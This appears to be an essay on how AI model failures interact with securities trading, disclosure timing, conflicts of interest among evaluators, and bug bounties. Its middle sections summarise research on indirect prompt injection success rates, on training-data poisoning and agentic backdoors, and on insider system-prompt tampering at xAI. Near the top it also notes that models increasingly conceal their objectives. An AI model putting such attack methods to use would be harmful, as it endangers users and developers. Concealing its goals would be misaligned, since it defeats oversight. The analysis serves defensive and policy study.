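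Anthropic also warned in its S-1 filing that a misaligned model could damage its code, its safety research or the training of later models, because its models write a growing share of the code and do some of the research. Models have also become better at concealing their objectives, and Anthropic warned that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It added that insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

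ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes a warning that the most capable models could meaningfully help people develop chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic described its safeguards as incomplete and wrote that they "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". According to Gizmodo, SpaceX had warned investors more narrowly before its own listing that Grok's brashness and its potential to create exploitative images might damage the company's reputation.

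Anthropic avoided a legal mistake by writing "have been" in the sentence about its safeguards, because describing a risk as hypothetical can mislead investors when it has already materialised. In 2018 Google found a bug in its social network, Google+, that could have exposed the data of up to 500,000 accounts. It kept the bug secret for months, while its parent, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. An American appeals court ruled in 2021 that shareholders could sue on those grounds, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

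Such broad warnings leave a short seller with less to reveal, but the passages that Nolan and ABC News quote describe kinds of failure without giving their frequency, so a report that one important safeguard failed in 30% of attempts could still surprise the market. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to look for disclosures of material safety incidents, and expected that failures would become more costly as AI agents gain access to real systems.

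### Publishing sooner without helping attackers

Shortening the window gives insiders less time to trade, but the public may then learn of a flaw before the developer has fixed it. The length of the window is also only part of the problem. A rough measure of the opportunity is

person-days of advance knowledge = people who know × days until publication

If 30 people know about a flaw for 90 days, the total is 2,700 person-days. If the developer instead warns 500 customers and officials five days before publication, the total is 2,500. A rule that shortened the wait but let many more people know in advance would therefore achieve little. Counting person-days unrealistically treats everyone as equally likely to trade, but it is a useful check on proposals based only on the number of days.

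A developer that can block a dangerous input within hours can publish the same evening. It has little reason to keep the incident secret for three months, though a manufacturer of heart implants might have good reason to. Waiting is also hard to justify if Moussouris was right and the flaw has no real fix. A longer wait makes more sense when a fix is coming and customers have to install it themselves.

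Publishing in two stages can help in those cases. Project Zero, Google's security research team, has done this since July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announces which company and product are affected and when it intends to publish the details. An AI developer could similarly announce that it was investigating a serious failure in a named model, and explain the method only after fixing the failure. Outsiders could then trade on the same basic fact as insiders. But the announcement would still prompt attackers to search for the failure, and insiders would still know more about how bad it was. A vague notice might also lower the share price more than the full facts would.

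Many jailbreaks work on several developers' models, so a researcher who reports one to a single company may leave its competitors' users exposed. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a coordination centre that would pass reports to every developer affected. The centre would solve this problem, but its staff would have some of the best information in the industry to trade on.

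Google's researchers told Intel in June 2017 about processor flaws that became public in January 2018. In November 2017, while companies were still coordinating their response, Intel's chief executive sold all the shares that company rules allowed him to sell. Intel said the sale was unrelated to the flaws and followed a trading plan, but he had adopted the plan after Intel learned of them. He does not appear to have faced charges. A coordination centre could require each company to list everyone who knows about an incident and stop them from trading until it is published. European law already requires companies to keep lists of insiders.

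An incident report should also reach everyone at once. Companies usually announce their earnings when the stock market is closed, so that investors have time to read the results. A developer could do the same with an incident report, although crypto platforms that offer contracts on its shares never close. If several developers' systems have the same flaw, the developers should publish together. Otherwise, the first to publish would suffer the whole fall in confidence, and anyone who knew the others were about to follow could bet against them.

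The framework that Anthropic and the government discussed in June could help if it produced an agreed scale for the severity of jailbreaks. At the time, they were arguing about severity while deciding whether to withdraw the models. With a published scale, a researcher could rate a flaw before contacting anyone, and investors could compare it with earlier ones. Raters could still be biased, so the reasons for each rating would also have to be public.

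### Conflict-of-interest rules for evaluators

An evaluator who has confidential access to a model should not be able to bet on what the tests will find. To protect independence, American rules already bar accounting firms, and the people who work on an audit, from owning shares or options in the company they audit. A ban for AI evaluators should cover bets in both directions, because an evaluator who owns a developer's shares might overlook bad news, and one who has shorted them might exaggerate it.

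Restrictions on evaluators' trading should also cover more than the developer's own shares. An evaluator could profit by buying a competitor's shares or an event contract on the model's release date, and the bets on KPMG's audit clients show that even small contracts can be tempting. A workable rule would run from the day the evaluator gets access until a few days after the results are public, and would also apply to the evaluator's household. It would exempt broad index funds, because one developer's failure barely affects them.

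The main objection is that few people can do this work, and many of them have worked for developers and been paid partly in shares. Forcing them all to sell would leave even fewer people to do it. For former employees, disclosure and a ban on new trades may be enough, provided that someone without shares reviews their conclusions. It is hard for an evaluation organisation to justify the same exception for short positions, because employees don't receive them as pay.

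Researchers who find a flaw in a public model, by contrast, have accepted no duty and may depend on trading profits to pay for the work. Banning their trades would remove the benefits of short-and-disclose as well as its dangers. Instead, they should disclose any position when they publish, as Muddy Waters did with St. Jude, and say whether they plan to close it immediately.

Official reporting forms could ask about the reporter's financial interests. New York's law allows members of the public, as well as developers, to report incidents. According to IRMI, a report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. IRMI does not list the reporter's financial interests among the requirements. A trader could file an exaggerated report, then tell journalists that a state agency had received a complaint about the developer.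 The Department of Financial Services could probably use its rulemaking power to add the question.

The agency should ask anyone who reports a flaw about all their financial interests, not only short positions. Amazon, which reported the flaw in Fable, owned part of Anthropic, rented it computers and competed with it. If officials had asked for a written list of those interests, they would still have had to decide whether the flaw was dangerous, but they might have sought a second opinion from someone with none of them. A conflict of interest justifies checking a report, but not ignoring it. The agency should also keep the answer from the developer until publication, because a developer that learned of a short position might try to discredit the researcher instead of fixing the flaw.

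### Fear of traders as an excuse for secrecy

Traders with inside knowledge profit from secrecy. Once a failure is public, a developer's engineer has no advantage over anyone else in trading on it. A company might still claim that it can't describe its failures because short sellers would exploit them. Publishing does help people who had already bet against the company, but keeping a fault secret doesn't protect customers from it.

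Companies sometimes hide failures to protect themselves. Google decided not to disclose the Google+ bug after an internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators' attention. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticizes Anthropic for telling investors a great deal about what could go wrong for them and little about the risks to everyone else. Investors and users often need the same facts, but a hospital that relies on a faulty model needs to know about the fault whether or not it affects the share price.

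A developer has a good reason to withhold the details of an attack while it works on a fix. It should be able to tell a regulator what the fix is, when it expects to finish, and which details would help an attacker. Fear of a fall in its share price does not justify withholding them. A fixed publication date would make it harder for the developer to keep using security as an excuse for delay, particularly if the regulator had to approve any extension.

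A developer could also use insider-trading rules to silence employees, by labeling every safety problem material nonpublic information and warning staff that discussing it is illegal. That warning would be misleading, because passing on a secret normally counts as insider trading only if the source benefits personally. An SEC rule also bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible violations to the agency. California's law protects some employees who report serious dangers. New York removed whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act before it became final, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Any new trading ban for evaluators and staff should therefore explicitly leave them free to talk to regulators.

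## Making model failures harder to cause and easier to verify

A trader betting against an AI developer may want only a failure that the public can see, whereas hackers usually want the developer's data and people who jailbreak a chatbot usually want the answer it refused to give. The trader can try hundreds of times, keep the worst result, buy put options and publish the next day. A low average failure rate protects most customers but does little to stop this.

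VentureBeat reports that a single malicious instruction succeeded 17.8% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, when the model was operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with the safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. If each attempt on the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would be 98% likely to succeed within 20 attempts, so some tasks must have been much harder to attack than others. A developer worried about a public failure should therefore measure how often a persistent attacker fails on every attempt, as well as the average success rate per attempt.

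### Malicious inputs

AI agents read emails, web pages and files that strangers wrote. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that material, hoping the agent will follow them as if they came from its user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of them from 2025. Of those attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants were competing for prizes, and nothing suggests that any of them had bet against a developer.

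In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and then hid it from the user. A trader who wants publicity doesn't need the agent to hide anything, so the published success rates understate how often such a trader would succeed. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and the more robust models did so in 1% to 3%. But participants could read the agent's whole conversation before writing their attack, which a real outsider usually can't.

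Attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, but attacks on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. This is a problem for someone betting against the developer of a robust model, because the same attack will probably embarrass its competitors too.

A simple defence can help a lot against simple attacks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the American developer Reflection AI, compares 11 models that anyone can download. Testers planted the same message in 949 tasks for each model, and the models followed it between 0% and 43.4% of the time. When the testers added a short instruction to ignore commands found in retrieved material, the worst model's rate fell from 43.4% to 1.1%, and the rate for Beam, the company's own model, fell from 3.1% to 0.3%. Reflection AI limits its conclusion to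 this one attack because the planted message never changed, whereas people in the competition could adjust their attacks after each refusal.

Stricter filters can also block harmless requests. Anthropic accepted this when it chose a wide safety margin for its model Fable 5.1.

### Poisoned training data

Language models learn from huge amounts of public text, and an attacker can write some of it. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to find out how much an attacker would need to write. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

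With 250 of these documents in the training data, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally without it. The attack failed with 100 documents. The largest model needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, although it learned from over 20 times as much clean text and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be impractical for a large model.

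The experiment tested only part of the attack. The researchers put the documents directly into the training data, chose a very simple behaviour, and did not test whether it would persist after the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Two studies from 2026 address these gaps.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment planted on a web page would reach a model. They used saved copies of pages to avoid harming real sites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. Software that extracts a page's text kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to remove poor text:

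0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

To get 250 comments into the data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Software could do that, but the operation would be much larger and more visible than writing 250 documents.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a more harmful behaviour, downloading and running an attacker's program. They trained small models on poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. When 0.1% of the training text was poisoned and the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest model did this at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test requests, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols. With the rare trigger and 2,500 poisoned documents, the figure fell to 1.4% in a single training run. A damaging action that survives later training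 therefore seems much harder to plant than gibberish.

The two studies reached opposite results on whether larger models are safer. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the attack became stronger as model size increased from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another and found that larger models kept less of it after they were trained to follow instructions. The studies planted different behaviours, and all the models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so neither result can be safely extended to those.

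Someone who poisons training data doesn't know which model will be trained on the documents or when it will be released, so it is hard to plan a trade around the attack at first. Once the model is public, the attacker can test the trigger phrase privately and choose when to reveal it. The demonstration would be unusually convincing because anyone could type the phrase and see the result. The trade would still depend on investors caring about a fault that ordinary customers might never encounter. No trader is known to have tried this.

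### Changes by insiders

An employee can change a model's behaviour much faster than a poisoner can. At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody at xAI changed Grok's system prompt, the instructions that the chatbot receives before every conversation. Grok then began telling users of X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about baseball or video games. According to Newsday (2025), xAI fixed the problem that day and explained it nearly two days after the change. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that the employee had circumvented its process for reviewing changes.

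*xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) describes a similar, earlier incident in February. Grok had received instructions to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone.

No trading motive is known in either case. The company had no listed shares, and the reports do not mention a bet. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that xAI did not say what happened to the people responsible for the May change, so the public knows little about why they did it. But the incident shows that one person could make a widely used model fail in public within hours, at a time they chose.

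After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor its answers around the clock. Less than two months later, Grok was publishing antisemitic posts. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an update to other code, which had accidentally brought back old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot. If the promised review covered only direct edits to the prompts, it could have missed this update.

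### Preventing and containing a failure

Two-person review should therefore cover the model, its system prompt and any code that can alter either. When one employee proposes a change, the software blocks its release until a second person, who did not help write it, approves it. The software also records both names and what changed. An insider who wants to cause a failure then needs a careless reviewer or an accomplice, who might go to the police, as Robin Hanson's argument about recruits suggests. Someone who has to approve 40 changes a day may not read them all closely, and two honest people can overlook the same mistake.

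A developer can trace poisoned data more easily by recording where each training document came from, when it was collected and which models were trained on it. If a strange phrase later triggers a failure, the developer can search for that phrase, find other documents from the same source and remove them before training again. These records are less useful for prevention, because an attacker may plant a comment on a respectable website. Screening the text is also unreliable. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports tests of several filters on 5,040 ordinary examples and 100 poisoned ones. Most versions of the filters found none of the poisoned examples, and the best missed most of them.

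Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before it takes them, since a dangerous command looks much the same whatever triggered it. A developer can run the agent in an isolated environment, give it access only to what the task requires, and ask a person to approve risky steps. These measures would not stop a chatbot from writing something offensive, because the harm comes from the words themselves.

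Releasing a new version in stages limits how many people a fault can reach. Suppose customers have 20 million conversations a day with a developer's model, and a new version fails in one of every 20,000. If the developer gives it to 1% of customers first, about ten conversations will fail on the first day instead of 1,000. Ten may be enough for the developer to notice the problem and stop the release. But a saboteur among that 1% would still get a recording of a failure, and a planted trigger would cause no failures until someone used it. Ordinary tests would not reveal the trigger either. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned models did about as well on standard tests as clean ones.

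Monitoring can catch people while they are still searching for a failure. Dziemian and colleagues grouped successful attacks by how similar their wording was, and one group of 63 near-copies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A developer could look for similar patterns across its accounts, then fix the weakness before anyone publishes it. However, a lone attacker may leave no pattern. Someone can make 200 attempts in an afternoon, and will probably succeed at least once even if each attempt has only a 0.5% chance of working. Honest security researchers also send many similar prompts, so the developer should respond to a match by looking for a flaw, not by automatically closing the account.

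When a failure becomes public, the quickest remedy is usually to return to an earlier version. The developer should keep one ready and let any engineer on duty restore it alone, while requiring two people to approve anything new. Otherwise the review meant to slow down saboteurs will also delay the repair. Restoring an earlier version works well against a changed prompt, but may not help against poisoned data, because the earlier version may have learned from the same documents. It will also rarely be fast enough to stop a trader from profiting, since share prices can react within minutes, as Emulex's did when Mark Jakob's fake press release drove it down in 16 minutes.

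### Checking a claimed failure

Disputes about AI failures often begin with disagreement over what counts as a failure. Soon after Anthropic released Fable 5, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and the company replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Whoever checks such a claim should therefore write down what would count as a failure before running any tests, and also has to allow for scoring mistakes. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and another Anthropic model on 7,826 harmful requests and had every apparent jailbreak independently judged a second time.

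The next step is to recreate the original conditions. The developer needs to have kept the exact model version, its system prompt and settings, and the full conversation, if its contracts and privacy law allow that. It also needs a copy of any outside content the model read. In July 2025, Grok 4 gave bad answers when people asked for its surname. xAI's explanation, reported in Willison (2025), was that the model had searched the web and found a viral joke about itself. Someone who repeated the question a month later might have got different search results and wrongly concluded that the earlier answers were fake.

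The checker then runs the same input many times. Suppose a short seller publishes a recording of a coding assistant revealing a password and claims that this happens a third of the time. The developer answers that it happens less than once in 1,000 attempts. An outside laboratory repeats the request 1,000 times under the original conditions and counts 30 failures. The estimated rate is 3%, and the 95% confidence interval is approximately

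0.03 ± 1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 1,000) = 0.03 ± 0.011

or 1.9% to 4.1%. A method that produces such intervals captures the true rate about 95% of the time. Both public statements are far outside this one. The short seller found a real flaw and exaggerated it about tenfold, and the developer understated it about thirtyfold.

If the laboratory sees no failures, this formula gives an interval of zero width, which would wrongly suggest certainty. A better rule is that after *n* attempts without a failure, the true rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*. In one of Reflection AI's tests, Beam with the added instruction resisted all 560 attacks, so its failure rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 560, or about 0.5%. At that rate, an agent that met 1,000 such messages a day might obey five of them. By the same rule, a developer needs about 6,000 attempts without a failure to cast serious doubt on a claimed rate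 of one in 2,000, which would cost $60 at one cent per attempt.

A few failed attempts to reproduce an attack prove very little. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many did not work again, and even on the more robust models they worked only somewhat more than half the time. An attack that works half the time has a 3% chance of failing five times in a row, but a developer would learn almost nothing from a single failed attempt. A model's high failure rate in the laboratory also doesn't show how often customers encounter the problem, because few of them may ever type that request.

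The developer should publish the number of attempts and failures, along with the test conditions. If it has already published realistic failure rates, investors learn less from a recording of a single failure. Reflection AI disclosed that Beam obeyed planted instructions in about 3% of tests without the added defence, and that several competitors did better. A video of Beam obeying such an instruction would add little to that disclosure, but a similar video could embarrass a company that had promised its model would never do so.

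Neither the developer nor the short seller is neutral, so somebody else should run the decisive test. CAISI, the AI testing centre at the American standards agency NIST, worked on the competition with its British counterpart, and both received the full set of attacks. They have relevant experience, but a government may have its own dispute with a developer, as Anthropic found in June 2026. Private testers such as Gray Swan, which ran the competition, also work for developers. A developer could reduce the risk of bias by agreeing on a panel of testers in advance, letting critics choose which one runs the test, and paying testers the same fee whatever they find.

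The tester also needs to know that it has received the right model. At each release, the developer could publish a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. A tester with access to the files could then confirm that they match the released version without making them public. Keeping old versions available takes money and computing power, so the developer might promise to preserve each one for a year. If someone learned of a flaw but reported it only after that year, their claim would be harder to check.

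### Bounties compared with trading profits

In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty programme that rewards reports of safety problems that do not qualify as security flaws. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled its private programme's reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. A universal jailbreak is one method that defeats all the safeguards in a test about biological dangers. The Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that Google's programme accepted several kinds of attack but excluded jailbreaks, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had no programme.

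Competitions pay most people much less. Dziemian and colleagues' competition had a prize fund of $40,000, or about $86 per participant. Gray Swan says an earlier competition offered $171,800 and paid 161 people, an average of about $1,070 each. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the study of that earlier competition, reports more than 60,000 successful attacks, so the prizes averaged less than $3 per successful attack.

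To compare a bounty with a legal short sale, a researcher can calculate the position at which the two pay the same on average:

break-even position = bounty × chance of receiving it ÷ expected fall in the share price

| Way to earn from a flaw | Average payment |
|---|---|
| Bounty of $50,000 with a 50% chance of acceptance | $25,000 |
| Short sale of $20,000, if the shares fall 2% on average | $400 |
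| Short sale of $1.25 million, same fall | $25,000 |
| Short sale of $7.7 million, same fall | $154,000 |

A researcher with ordinary savings should therefore prefer the bounty, which also carries no risk of a trading loss. A hedge fund could easily make more from the trade, but developers don't need to match that, because most people who find flaws can't place a bet that large. Developers need to pay promptly and accept more kinds of failure, since a $50,000 reward for biological jailbreaks offers nothing to someone who has found that a coding assistant leaks passwords.

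OpenAI's private programme also requires participants to sign a confidentiality agreement. This discourages them from trading on flaws they find, but it lets the developer control when the public learns of those flaws, which was Justine Bone's objection to bounties for medical devices. An agreement that expired after 90 days would give the developer time to fix a flaw without letting it keep the report secret indefinitely.

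Bounties can also reward people for creating the flaws they report. An engineer could weaken a safeguard and tell a friend where to look so that the friend could claim the money. Before paying a large reward, a developer should check when the weakness first appeared and who approved the change that introduced it. Someone who mainly wanted revenge, like Roger Duronio, would probably not have taken a bounty.
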